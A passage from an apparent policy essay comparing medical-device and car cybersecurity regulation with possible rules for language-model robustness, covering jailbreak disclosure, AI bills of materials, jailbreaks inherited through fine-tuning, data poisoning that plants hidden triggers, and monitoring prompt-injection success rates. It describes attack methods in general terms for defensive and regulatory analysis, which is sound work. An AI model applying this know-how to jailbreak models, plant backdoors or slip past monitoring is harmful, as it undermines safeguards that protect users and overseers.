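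Publishing a jailbreak gives attackers nearly everything they need to use it. Anyone can paste text into a chatbot, whereas exploiting a published flaw in a medical pump often takes equipment and skill. Blocking that exact text won't stop variants, and other providers may not have heard of it. If the jailbreak helps someone make a biological weapon, no precaution that potential victims could take would justify publishing it early.

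Treating prompt injections and jailbreaks differently would resolve much of this disagreement. Users and deployers at risk from a prompt injection can often act on a warning, so there is a strong case for publishing how the attack works after a fixed period, even if the model is still vulnerable. Usually only the provider can act on jailbreaks that could cause mass harm. In those cases, the public can learn that the safeguard failed, and for how long, without seeing the prompt that defeated it.

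*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language model systems, shows how a researcher can publish part of a finding. The public version describes the methods and results but leaves out the details that trigger the riskiest behaviour. Affected providers and peer reviewers can get the full records in confidence. They can also get a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets an auditor later confirm that nobody has altered the records.

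Withholding the details probably only delays a capable attacker. Someone who knows the general method can ask another language model to generate and test versions of it until one works. A delay of a few weeks may be long enough to train a better filter for a hosted model, but it helps much less with an open-weight model, because attackers can keep running the unpatched version.

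## Software bills of materials and their AI counterparts

A device maker can respond to a published flaw only if it knows that its product contains the flawed code. The URGENT/11 flaws of 2019 were in networking code included in several operating systems, so a device maker could have the flaws in its product without having heard of the code. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's software components, meant to let people quickly search for affected code. A similar list for a language model can identify the models and data used to build it, but it contains much less information about how the model will respond to an attack.

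### What an SBOM contains

In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set seven minimum fields for a software bill of materials. Five describe each component by its supplier, name, version, any other unique identifier, and dependency relationships (which components include which others). The other two give the list's author and the time of its last update.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, print part of a real SBOM for deepface, a face-recognition program. Three lines from one entry look like this:

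```
"name": "facenet-pytorch",
"version": "2.5.3",
"purl": "pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3"
```

The last line is a package URL, which combines the component's name and version with the public collection it came from. A program can use the URL to look up that exact component in a vulnerability database.

In July 2026, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with agencies from other countries, replaced the NTIA's list of minimum elements. It has 17 fields, including a new one for a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the component. A bigger change is that an SBOM should now cover components within components, however deep, whereas the NTIA had asked only for the top level. A top-level SBOM could have named a device's operating system but left out the networking code with the URGENT/11 flaws.

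The FDA, whose guidance predates this update and still refers to an NTIA document, also asks for each component's level of support, such as actively maintained or abandoned, and the date when support ends. If nobody maintains a component, nobody will fix the next flaw, even if the component has no known flaws now. The FDA therefore wants a plan for updating or replacing outside components when their support runs out.

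### Searching for Log4j

Log4j is a free software library that many Java programs use to log events. In December 2021 its users learned of a flaw called Log4Shell. The library treated parts of the text it logged as instructions, so an attacker could make a program run their code by typing a certain line into, say, a login box. This is a lot like prompt injection, except that Log4j's maintainers could remove the feature that looked for instructions in log messages.

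A device maker with an SBOM for every product could respond as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. An advisory names the component and the affected versions, which include 2.14.1.
2. The company's software searches the SBOMs of all 60 of its products, including older versions still in use, and finds an affected version in four.
3. Engineers assess those four. One product includes the library but never runs it. Another uses it to record text that arrives over the network, which is much more serious.
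4. The company tells its customers which products are affected. It can also publish this in a machine-readable format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), so that a hospital whose own search found Log4j in an unaffected product need not investigate further.
5. The company repairs the affected products, under its ordinary patching duties.

A common objection is that a list by itself fixes nothing, and CISA agrees that an SBOM alone "is data about software components". A hospital that finds Log4j in a pump usually can't replace the library, and if the pump can't accept updates, neither can the manufacturer. But the list saves the time it would take to examine the other 56 products and question their suppliers. That matters when attackers are already using the flaw, as they were within days of Log4Shell's publication.

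### A list for the FDA and a looser duty for carmakers

Section 524B requires a software bill of materials (SBOM) for every cyber device unless the FDA has exempted it. The SBOM must include commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The company must give it to the FDA, but the statute does not require the company to give hospitals a copy. The FDA's guidance describes the SBOM as a useful part of the information for users.

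The FDA also asks the company to identify every known vulnerability in the listed components, explain how it looked for them, assess the risk of each, and describe the safeguards. The company should design out any flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A reviewer can search for the listed components independently and see whether the company missed a vulnerability, which makes this duty unusually easy to check.

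Congress and the FDA settled on a narrower list than the agency first proposed. A 2018 FDA draft called for a "cybersecurity bill of materials" covering hardware as well as software (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance clarifies SBOM requirements*). Manufacturers objected to the burden, and the FDA dropped the hardware requirement in 2022.

UNECE's R155 does not require an SBOM. Instead, a carmaker must collect and verify information through its supply chain to show that it identifies and manages risks from suppliers, and the authority checks this from documents. The carmaker's management system must also deal with dependencies on "contracted suppliers", a phrase that fits the maker of a radio unit better than the volunteers behind a free library, who have no contract. The carmaker's risk assessment should still cover bugs in free software, but an inspector who wants to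 know which cars contain Log4j has no list to search. The American approach is the better model for an AI law, as long as the lists are reasonably accurate.

### How accurate the lists are

SBOMs are becoming common, but the tools that generate them often produce different results. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations had an SBOM strategy or were planning one. In their own study, they ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 public software projects, once in October 2024 and again a year later, and collected 55,444 SBOMs. Agreement between tools on which packages a project contained averaged between 7.84% and 12.77%, depending on the programming language. Even new versions of the same tool often produced different results from old ones.

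The accuracy of an SBOM depends largely on the information available to the tool that generates it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, which found 43.78% and 32.71% of the components of JavaScript projects, respectively, but 100% and 83.85% of those of Rust projects. If a project had no lockfile, a file recording the exact version of every component, both tools produced an empty list. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that tools gave accurate and consistent results when they had lockfiles. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) reports that the SBOMs GitHub generates automatically often lack exact versions, so a search for vulnerabilities has to either flag components that may be safe or ignore some that are vulnerable.

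These results cast doubt on CISA's belief that recipients of an SBOM can now expect accurate data. The agency wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't listed, but a list that omits more than half of a product's components can't support that conclusion. The studies examined public code, though, not the lists that manufacturers send to the FDA. A device maker controls how it builds its software and could produce a much more complete list, so a law might reasonably require it to generate the list from the build.

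Even an accurate list produces many false alarms. In *A Reality Check*, 92.0% of the manually checked vulnerability alerts were false, mainly because the product never ran the vulnerable code. Tracing which functions a program calls removed 61.9% of the false alerts. If the tracing removed no genuine ones, 100 alerts would fall to about 43, of which 35 would be false.

Many SBOMs leave out the dependency relationships between components, so a tool may wrongly assume that a component is out of reach, and ignore its flaws, because the list shows no path to it from the main program. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, examined 78,612 SBOMs from public code and found that 52.9% of the readable ones listed no relationships at all. One automated generator had produced nearly half of the collection, but without its files the share was still 42.3%. In a small test on 18 SBOMs, with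 the separate warning for exploited flaws switched off, relying on the listed relationships hid 5 of 14 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, including Log4Shell. Tracing the code to check whether a component can be reached is slower but much safer.

### What governments want in an AI list

AI products contain ordinary software, so ordinary SBOMs already apply to them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA noted in 2023 that the lists should also include AI models and the data they depend on. In June 2025 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries set out what such a list might look like in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), under the joint leadership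 of the German and Italian agencies, published 50 voluntary minimum elements in seven groups.

| Subject | Examples of what the list should include |
|---|---|
| Models | Version, producer, hash of the weights, training methods, known limitations, and lineage (the model it came from) |
| Data | Origin, collection and labelling methods, hash, sensitivity, and any dataset from which it derives |
| Dependencies | Libraries, frameworks, the system's tools, and the outside services it exchanges data with |
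| Security | Input and output filters, robustness training, prompt injection controls, known vulnerabilities, and security test results |

The two main SBOM formats can hold much of this information. CycloneDX, from OWASP, has a component type for machine-learning models. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has separate profiles for AI and for datasets. An AI bill of materials can therefore extend a product's existing SBOM.

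The G7's elements have two gaps that a legislator should fill. They omit the support status and end-of-support date that the FDA wants, even though providers retire models and publishers stop maintaining open ones. They also omit how much an AI system can decide on its own. The working group considered a field for this and recognised that it would help in assessing the damage from an attack, but left it out because countries may handle autonomy differently. The fields for tools and outside services cover part of this, but a deployer also needs to know what an email assistant may do without asking.

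### AI lists in practice

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tried to generate these lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They used OWASP's generator, which collects whatever information a model's page provides and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

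Nearly all the lists included basic identification, but the fields that matter more for security were usually missing. Thirty-nine percent of the lists named a dataset, 17% included technical limitations and 10% included a safety-risk assessment. None of the almost 98,000 lists had an entry for intended use, which may partly reflect how the generator reads the pages. The score also counts whether a field contains text, regardless of quality, and only 211 lists had a meaningful description of the model.

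A legal duty would presumably lead publishers to fill in more fields, but regulators would have trouble checking the entries. An inspector can analyse a pump's software and find a library the manufacturer forgot to list, but nobody can reliably recover a complete list of training datasets from a model's weights. Erfan and colleagues describe a partial solution called AIBoMGen, which creates a signed record during training, including hashes of the datasets, so that later changes to the record can be detected. It works only for models trained with such a system, and a large share of today's products are built on models that weren't.

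### Weaknesses inherited from a base model

Many companies take an existing base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own purpose. If the base model is easy to jailbreak, the fine-tuned one may be too.

*One Leak Away* (2025) tested this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses a model's internal numbers to adjust a prompt repeatedly until the model complies with a forbidden request. The researchers generated jailbreaks on several base models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Jailbreaks carried over to a fine-tuned model significantly better when they were made on its own base than on an unrelated one. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning leaves much of the base model's internal representation of text intact, including the features that jailbreaks exploit.

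An AI bill of materials would help companies trace this kind of inheritance. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes an open model to answer customers' questions, and someone publishes a jailbreak for that open model. The insurer can search its lists, find the assistant built on the model, and test the jailbreak on it. Without the lineage field, the insurer might not realize that its assistant could be vulnerable, especially if it had bought the assistant from another company. The field has to list every earlier model, just as CISA wants software lists to include components within components, because a model may be a compressed copy of a fine-tuned version of someone else's base model.

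The match is weaker evidence of a flaw than it is for Log4j. An engineer who finds Log4j version 2.14.1 knows the faulty code is there and has to work out whether an attacker can reach it, but the insurer knows only that its assistant is more likely than others to have the weakness, and must attack the assistant to find out. The evidence is also about jailbreaks, so we can only guess whether prompt injections carry over in the same way.

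Finding no match is even less informative. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) points out that jailbreaks can also work on unrelated models. It gives the example of a prompt that got unsafe answers from both Llama-3-70B and the far smaller OPT-125m. This example is weak evidence, because OPT-125m is an older model that was never trained to refuse. But the paper also cites earlier studies in which prompts developed on open models worked on closed ones. CISA hopes that a recipient can rule out a software flaw when the affected component isn't listed, but a deployer can't rule out a jailbreak just because their model has a different base, and still has to test it.

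Publishing the lineage can also help attackers. Someone who learns which open model is behind a hosted assistant can download that model and practise on it without the provider noticing, and *One Leak Away* suggests that this practice would help them attack the assistant. CISA allows access controls on SBOMs, provided they don't keep the data from people authorised to have it. For hosted products, the provider could give the lineage to regulators and business customers without publishing it. Withholding it from the public would be pointless where the base model is already common knowledge, and a list that thousands of customers hold will probably leak eventually.

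### Poisoned data and missing advisories

A list of datasets could help when someone has tampered with one. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data so that the model learns a hidden behaviour, such as ignoring its safety rules whenever a certain phrase appears. If researchers discover the tampering, a developer with good records can find every model trained on that dataset and use the hash to check whether each was trained on the tampered version or an earlier, clean one.

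The search can begin only after someone has found the problem and announced it in a form that a program can match. For Log4j, the announcement included an identifier and a range of affected versions. Many jailbreaks don't qualify for a CVE identifier, so a provider could fill in every one of the G7's fields correctly and have almost nothing to compare them with. A law that required AI bills of materials would do little for robustness until some organisation kept a catalogue of known weaknesses in base models and datasets, with identifiers that the bills could use.

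### A field for robustness

The G7's elements include security metrics, such as robustness, but the working group doesn't specify how to measure it. For Claude Fable 5.1, an accurate entry could give either the low success rate from the fixed benchmark or the much higher one from the trained attacker. A deployer couldn't compare that rate with anything unless the entry also described the test conditions.

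The field for security controls has a similar limit. An entry for a prompt injection filter shows that the product has one, but most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke could have been listed there too. A deployer needs test results to see how the product behaves under attack. A bill of materials can only link to those results and identify the exact version they describe.

### When a hosted model changes without notice

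That version is hard to identify if a provider hosts the model and changes it without changing its name. The customer can't calculate a hash because it doesn't have the file. Under the G7's document, the list's author should then mark the hash as unknown.

CISA describes a similar problem with other software provided over the internet, which changes so often that sending customers a new list each time could overwhelm both sides. CISA suggests that customers could instead fetch a current snapshot automatically. If a language model provider attached a version identifier like R156's to every response, a customer's software could detect a new version, fetch the updated list and rerun its own tests.

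Customers would also need notice of changes. A provider could announce planned changes a few weeks ahead and emergency filters as soon as possible after installing them. The notice should describe the kind of change, since a deployer will want to test much more after new training than after a correction to a billing page.

Until providers offer this, a deployer can watch for changes itself. Suppose an insurer runs 200 tests each night, and planted instructions normally succeed in about 4 of them, or 2%. If 12 succeed one night, the model or its safeguards have probably changed, because chance alone would produce a result that bad less than once in a thousand nights. The insurer could suspend the assistant's riskier permissions while it asks the provider what happened. A steady 4 out of 200 is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the provider could have made the model more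 vulnerable to attacks that the insurer's tests don't include.

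## What the rules for devices and cars have achieved

Security rules can change what companies do without making their products much harder to attack, and a more secure product prevents no harm if nobody was going to attack it. Judging the rules therefore requires separate evidence on conduct, vulnerabilities and harm. For medical devices and cars, there is good evidence that companies changed their conduct. The evidence on vulnerabilities is patchy and easy to misread, and there is hardly any evidence on harm.

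### Cars that carmakers stopped selling

The clearest effect of R155 was to push carmakers to drop some older models. Before the regulation began to apply to existing vehicle types in the EU in July 2024, Porsche decided to withdraw the combustion-engine Macan and the 718 Boxster and Cayman there. Volkswagen dropped the Up, a small city car, and the Transporter T6.1 van. Audi, Renault and Smart also planned to stop making older models that did not meet the new standard, as Kaufmann (2024) reported in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models*.

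Volkswagen's brand chief, Thomas Schäfer, explained that the company would have had to fit a completely new electronic architecture, which would "simply be too expensive". A spokesperson for its van business added that the T6.1 had little time left and that its successors were already on sale. The Up was 12 years old (Hogg, 2024, *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models*). R155 probably brought these retirements forward, but the cars were unlikely to have stayed on sale for another decade without it. Mercedes-Benz said that the regulation had no effect on its range, so the cost seems to have fallen mainly on companies that were still selling old designs.

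A carmaker deciding whether to adapt an old model compares the cost of approval with the model's remaining sales, so it could withdraw a fairly secure car because few sales remained. The withdrawals therefore don't show that the cars were easy to hack. They also did nothing about cars already on the road, since the rule stopped only new registrations.

Porsche kept selling the 718 and the Macan in Britain, which did not yet recognise the regulation, according to Autocar UK's *UK keeps Porsches as EU cyber rules come in* (2024). Most other affected models were likely to disappear from Britain anyway, because carmakers build relatively few right-hand-drive cars and would not keep a production line open for them. So the rule affected some buyers outside its territory, but a company with a profitable enough model could keep selling it where the rule did not apply.

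### What the FDA's reviewers send back

*FDA Should Further Integrate Its Review of Cybersecurity*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), gives a rough baseline for how the FDA reviewed security before section 524B. It examined an unrepresentative sample of 22 submissions for networked devices that the FDA had cleared or approved in 2016. Reviewers did look for security documents and often asked for more, but the checklist they used to screen out incomplete submissions had no cybersecurity item, according to a summary by PubKGroup, a compliance news service. The template that guided their reviews had no specific security questions either.

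Reviewers now ask many such questions. The best available data on their objections come from *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies*, in which Espinosa, the founder of the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, analysed more than 30 FDA letters asking applicants for additional information. Espinosa counted each issue once per letter and used letters received up to August 2026.

| Subject of the objection | Share of letters | Typical problem |
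|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | 90% | No support status or end-of-support dates for components |
| Security controls | 70% | Passwords mentioned, but no password rules |
| Security testing | 70% | An automated scan offered as a penetration test |
| Information for users | 70% | No list of ports, or no instructions for getting updates |
| Risk assessment | 60% | No stated method or criteria for acceptable risk |
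| Threat model | 40% | No assumption that the network is hostile |

Every letter behind these percentages came from a job that Blue Goat Cyber worked on, and the analysis left out letters without cybersecurity content, so the percentages do not describe FDA submissions in general. The consultancy also sells help with the problems it counted. The figures are useful for seeing what reviewers look for, but not for estimating how many applications fail.

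Some of the objections are only about paperwork. At a 2025 conference, Chris Reed of the device maker Medtronic said the most common problem his company saw was that reviewers couldn't find a document they already had. Axel Wirth of the security company MedCrypt said the largest category he saw was documents that contradicted each other, such as a threat model that didn't match the design diagrams. But he said the second largest was outdated security protocols, which had led to rejections, as Craven (2025) reported in *MedCon*.

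Other objections also concern the product itself, so a company can't answer them just by reformatting a document. In one of the letters in Espinosa's sample, reviewers questioned components that were ten and sixteen years past the end of support. According to Medcrypt's *Navigating the 2026 FDA Cybersecurity Landscape* (2026), reviewers search public databases for flaws in the listed components and ask about any the company failed to mention. They also question findings that a penetration test rated as low risk if the company neither fixed them nor explained why not.

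Medtronic now gives reviewers a table showing where to find each item, and Reed said that deficiencies had become the exception. A regulator that reported such a fall in deficiencies as an improvement in security could be wrong, because the company may only have learned how to write an application.

### A settlement without a proven breach

In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act. The US government alleged that between February 2016 and September 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software and had no adequate programme for finding and fixing the flaws. It also accused Illumina of giving its product security staff too few resources and of falsely claiming that the software followed recognised security standards, according to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay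 $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

The government contended that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not a breach had occurred, as Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* explains. Illumina denied the allegations and said it had settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*. The settlement includes no finding of liability, so it is weak evidence about how insecure the sequencers were. It is better evidence that poor security processes can now cost a device maker money even when nobody can identify a victim.

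The settlement can't be credited to Section 524B. The complaint and the settlement relied on the FDA's older rules on manufacturing quality, as Morgan Lewis points out, and nearly all of the alleged conduct came before the new duties applied. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, started the case by suing on the government's behalf, and she received $1.9 million, about 19% of the total. She had presumably seen things that no reviewer could find in an application. The False Claims Act rewards insiders only where government money is involved, so it would not cover a company that sold exclusively to private hospitals.

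### Counting flaws in cars

One possible test of whether R155 made cars more secure is to count published vulnerabilities. Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, searched the US government's vulnerability database for flaws in automotive software and found 1,663 between 2018 and September 2024. They sorted the flaws by the component at fault. Their yearly counts, which come to three fewer than the overall total, add up as follows:

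| Year | All flaws | Chips and embedded systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 175 | 134 | 41 |
| 2019 | 363 | 334 | 29 |
| 2020 | 295 | 226 | 69 |
| 2021 | 297 | 209 | 88 |
| 2022 | 239 | 95 | 144 |
| 2023 | 174 | 22 | 152 |
| 2024, to September | 117 | 1 | 116 |

The figures could be used to argue for or against R155. The total in the first column of figures fell by more than half between 2019 and 2023, but the 2019 peak came from a burst of reports about Qualcomm chips, and the decline began before the regulation entered into force in January 2021. The count in the last column rose fivefold over the same four years.

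The critic's argument is nearly as weak. About a third of the 152 flaws in 2023 were in outside applications, such as software for charging, car rental and dealerships, which carmakers don't submit for approval as part of a vehicle. More researchers may also have been looking for flaws. A rule that makes companies search for flaws and publish them can raise the count for several years while the products improve. The average severity score fell from 8.08 in 2019 to 7.19 in 2024, but the mix of software changed so much that the drop is weak evidence about any particular kind of car.

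Vulnerability counts are easier to interpret when we know how much effort went into finding the vulnerabilities. Wang, Ning and colleagues ran eight hacking competitions in China between January 2023 and April 2024, and describe them in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026). Each competition lasted about 15 days and covered six car models. Teams got a car and its phone app but no technical documents. They then had to repeat each attack on a second car of the same model that they had no legitimate access to.

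The competitions produced 592 confirmed flaws in 48 models, or about 12 per model. Of these and another 57 that researchers had submitted separately, 38% were in the carmakers' online platforms and 32% in infotainment systems. The most common type, at 36%, was about as basic as the open port on Hospira's pump. These were authorisation flaws, in which a system fails to check whether someone is allowed to do what they are asking.

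Wang and colleagues also mention a flaw of this type that other researchers disclosed in September 2024. It was in Kia's web systems and let an attacker control a car remotely using only its licence plate number. A risk assessment under R155 should cover the carmaker's servers, but an inspector who repeats a few tests on a sample car could easily miss a badly protected web portal.

The competitions can't show whether R155 worked, because they took place in a country that does not apply it and there was no earlier round to compare them with. They could still serve as a baseline, because China has been preparing mandatory standards aligned with R155. Oberti, Abrate and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance*, expected these standards to apply to new models from January 2025. If the organisers repeated the competitions on those models with the same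 time and prize money, a fall from 12 flaws per model would be some evidence that the standards work. The first series cost about $51,000 in car rental and more than $340,000 in rewards, and took 98 person-months of work, which is not much for a test of a rule that governs an entire industry.

Official statistics may eventually help too. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security processed 107 automotive vulnerability and incident reports between February 2024 and March 2025, according to Silicon Saxony's *BSI*. A single period can't show a trend, and a later increase could again mean either less secure cars or better reporting.

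### Medical devices reveal their flaws slowly

The FDA's list of cybersecurity alerts can be stretched to support opposite conclusions. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, analysed all 18 alerts from June 2013 to January 2025. Four date from before 2018 and 14 from 2018 or later, and Menon takes the increase as a sign that threats have become more common and more serious. But only one of the 18 came after section 524B took effect in March 2023, so someone could use the same list to argue that the law had nearly solved the problem.

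The 18 alerts are not enough evidence for either conclusion. The FDA decides which flaws deserve an alert, and a single alert may concern one company's pump or an operating system found in more than two billion devices of all kinds. The law also can't have made much difference to older devices already in hospitals.

The one recent alert concerned two patient monitors, the Contec CMS8000 and the Epsimed MN-120, which display vital signs such as heartbeat and blood pressure in hospitals and homes. Flaws in the monitors could let outsiders access patient data or the monitors' functions. Serious flaws can therefore remain in devices on the market two years after the new duties began. The alert would be evidence against section 524B itself only if the FDA had authorised the monitors under that section.

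It may be too early to judge the newer devices. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* found that flaws became public on average 3.2 years after a health service bought the device. If a hospital bought a device on the day the new duties took effect, a delay of that length would last until mid-2026. The true average is probably longer, because the figure includes only flaws that have already been found. The same analysis rated 20% of the device flaws as critical, compared with 9.8% for products in general.

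Baselines from before the law exist, but they are hard to use. According to GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), the FBI reported that 53% of connected medical devices and other internet-connected equipment in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities in January 2022. A later survey could repeat that measurement, although the figure mixes medical devices with other equipment. Recalls are a worse guide. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Baker and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 1,845 recalls, and only 31 involved devices capable of wireless communication. Manufacturers then connected many more devices, so security recalls would have increased under almost any law.

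Time to patch, which the FDA already asks manufacturers for, would be a much better measure. If the agency published the figures for each year's devices, without naming companies, researchers could see whether newer devices get patches sooner.

### Almost no recorded injuries

The FDA knows of no injury or death connected with any of its 18 alerts. According to GAO, the US health department concluded in 2023 that device flaws did not appear to be among the most common ways attackers get into hospital systems. However, the WannaCry attack in 2017 affected devices from at least two manufacturers.

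Incident counts are much larger for cars, but most of the incidents aren't attacks that endanger a driver. The security company Upstream counted 494 publicly reported incidents in 2025 across the car industry and related transport services, with ransomware among the fastest-growing types, according to Used Car News' *AI Opens Automotive Tech to Cyber Attacks*. Ransomware usually hits a company's own computers. In 2022, for example, Toyota had to stop production after a suspected attack on a supplier, as Kaufmann notes. Such attacks are expensive, but R155 covers vehicle security, so a rise in factory ransomware doesn't mean the regulation has failed.

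When injuries are this rare, even a very effective rule has almost no visible effect on the statistics. Suppose that attacks on medical devices would injure someone once every ten years on average, and that the rules cut this in half. If such injuries happen at random, the chance of none in a given period is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number in that period. Over ten years, that chance is 37% without the rules and 61% with them, so a decade without injuries would be unsurprising either way.

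So a clean record can't justify the rules, especially since the record was also clean before them. The case for section 524B has to rest on what attackers could do, given the defibrillator demonstration and how many people a flaw in a widely used device could affect at once. Someone who doubts that anybody would want to carry out such an attack will reasonably think the rules cost too much, and the available data can't resolve the disagreement.

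### Cost, paperwork and the products left out

Manufacturers complained about the burden early on. When the FDA published its draft guidance, the industry association AdvaMed said it was unclear what makers of lower-risk devices had to provide, and Philips asked the agency how to scale the documents down, according to RAPS's *FDA cybersecurity draft guidance draws concern*. Blue Goat Cyber's *12 Reasons the FDA Rejects Medical Device Cybersecurity Submissions* estimates that one FDA letter objecting to a device's cybersecurity submission adds 8 to 12 weeks to its clearance.

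Such costs are probably hardest on small companies. If a threat model and a penetration test cost $200,000 (an illustrative figure), a company that sells 500,000 devices spends 40 cents on each, while one that sells 500 spends $400. A company with a single product also has no other income while it waits. Medtronic can afford a department that knows how to satisfy reviewers, so Reed may be judging by what is reasonable for Medtronic when he says he has never seen the FDA ask for anything unreasonable.

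Reed's other argument is stronger. Before section 524B let the agency reject a device for bad security alone, the agency had to connect each weakness to the device's safety or effectiveness, which he said was often difficult. He called the change "generally a good thing", even though he works for a company that bears its cost.

The complaint that reviewers mostly find faults in documents is also weaker than it seems, because a better description lets someone notice when a protection is bad, even though it doesn't make the device safer by itself. Reviewers repeatedly told companies in Espinosa's sample that "only a high level description was provided" of a security control, which left them unable to tell whether the control was excellent or nearly useless.

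A more serious problem is that some documents never reach the people who need them. Oberti and colleagues report that carmakers often do not disclose a vehicle's full architecture, and that companies in the supply chain do not consistently share their risk assessments. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the supplier may therefore be unable to work out how dangerous the flaw is in a particular car, even though the carmaker has already done much of that analysis.

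Old products are the largest gap, because section 524B applies to them only if the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new application. Morgan Lewis points out that the FDA's 2025 guidance did not explain how a device that can't accept patches could then meet the requirements. This gives the manufacturer a reason to leave an old device unchanged, which may be the worst outcome for the hospital using it.

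R155 has the opposite difficulty, because a carmaker's duties last until the final vehicle of a type is off the road. The German carmakers' association, VDA, says this is not feasible in practice and wants a defined end to security support (*Einführung eines "End of Cybersecurity Supports (EoCSS)" in die UN ECE R155*, 2025). Germany's largest motoring club, ADAC, is lobbying against any shortening of the duty (*Verhinderung einer Absenkung bzw. Befristung von Cybersecurity-Vorgaben an die Hersteller*, 2026). In their position paper, *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)*, the carmakers accept that the management systems required by R155 reduce risk. This is a notable concession from the companies that pay for those systems, though the paper was written for lobbying and does not measure the reduction.

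### What this record can predict for language models

The device and car rules are a fairly good guide to how AI companies would behave. If an authority could keep a language model product off the market, providers would probably produce the required evidence, and some would withdraw older models instead of bringing them up to standard. They could also keep selling a model in countries without the rule, as Porsche did with its cars. This would be easier with a hosted model, since the provider needs no separate production line and can often block access by country.

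Regulators should also expect applications in the first few years to contain many documents that contradict each other. A later fall in objections would be poor evidence that robustness had improved, for the same reason that Medtronic's table is poor evidence that pacemakers have become safer.

The Illumina case suggests that some enforcement might need no new AI law. An AI company that sold an assistant to a US government agency and knowingly exaggerated the assistant's resistance to prompt injection might face a similar claim. The government would have to show that the statement was false, which would be easier if the company had promised a specific attack success rate under specific conditions than if it had only called the product secure.

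The record on harm is a much worse guide to language models, because attacks on them are far more frequent and pass through the provider's own computers. Suppose an email assistant receives 100 messages a day that contain planted instructions, and 10% of them succeed. The provider randomly gives half of its users a new safeguard that cuts the rate to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, it would need about 435 attacks in each group, which would take about nine days. The hypothetical decade of device attacks was too short to detect a reduction of the same size.

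Counting real attacks would take longer, because the same message sent to 500 users is closer to one trial than to 500. Attackers may also need a few weeks to find a way around the safeguard, so a good result in the first nine days might not last. The provider would have to keep the comparison running, knowingly leaving some users with weaker protection.

A provider can also count only the attacks it recognises, and successful attacks are likely to be the hardest to recognise. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the provider's monitoring detects 90% of the failures but only 30% of the successes. The provider will record 810 failures and 30 successes and report an attack success rate of 3.6%, when the true rate is 10%. Better monitoring would raise the reported rate, just as searching harder for flaws in cars raises the number found. A regulator who compared providers on their own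 figures would therefore penalise the one that monitored most carefully.

Some harms would remain as hard to measure as attacks on pacemakers. A provider can at least find the message in its logs when an assistant sends a file to a stranger, but if a jailbroken chatbot explains how to make a dangerous pathogen, the provider may have a record of the answer and not of what the user did with it. Attacks that could kill many people are also so rare that years without one would be almost no evidence that the safeguards work. A regulator would have to judge those safeguards by what testers manage to do with permission, as the FDA did with defibrillators and pumps.

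## What AI law already requires on robustness

The FDA and the authorities that approve cars can keep a product off the market if its maker has done poor security work. AI law rarely gives officials that power over a language model. The European Union's AI Act will require robustness, but only for certain uses and not before December 2027. Its rules for the most powerful models already apply, and they require companies to test for weaknesses but don't set a required result. California and New York mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

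### An "appropriate" level of robustness

The AI Act's main security duties, in Article 15, apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams. Whether a language model is high-risk therefore depends on how it is used. The model that scores CVs in David C's example would be high-risk, but an assistant that reads someone's private email usually would not, regardless of how much it could leak.

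A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article lists attacks that providers should address where appropriate: poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

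An instruction hidden in a CV fits this description well, since the applicant is a third party and the input is designed to make the model err. Jailbreaks fit less well. A recruiter who jailbreaks the firm's own CV tool has permission to use it, so the provider could argue that no unauthorised third party was involved. A regulator could answer that permission to score CVs doesn't include permission to defeat the safeguards. Both readings seem reasonable, and the Act doesn't settle which is correct.

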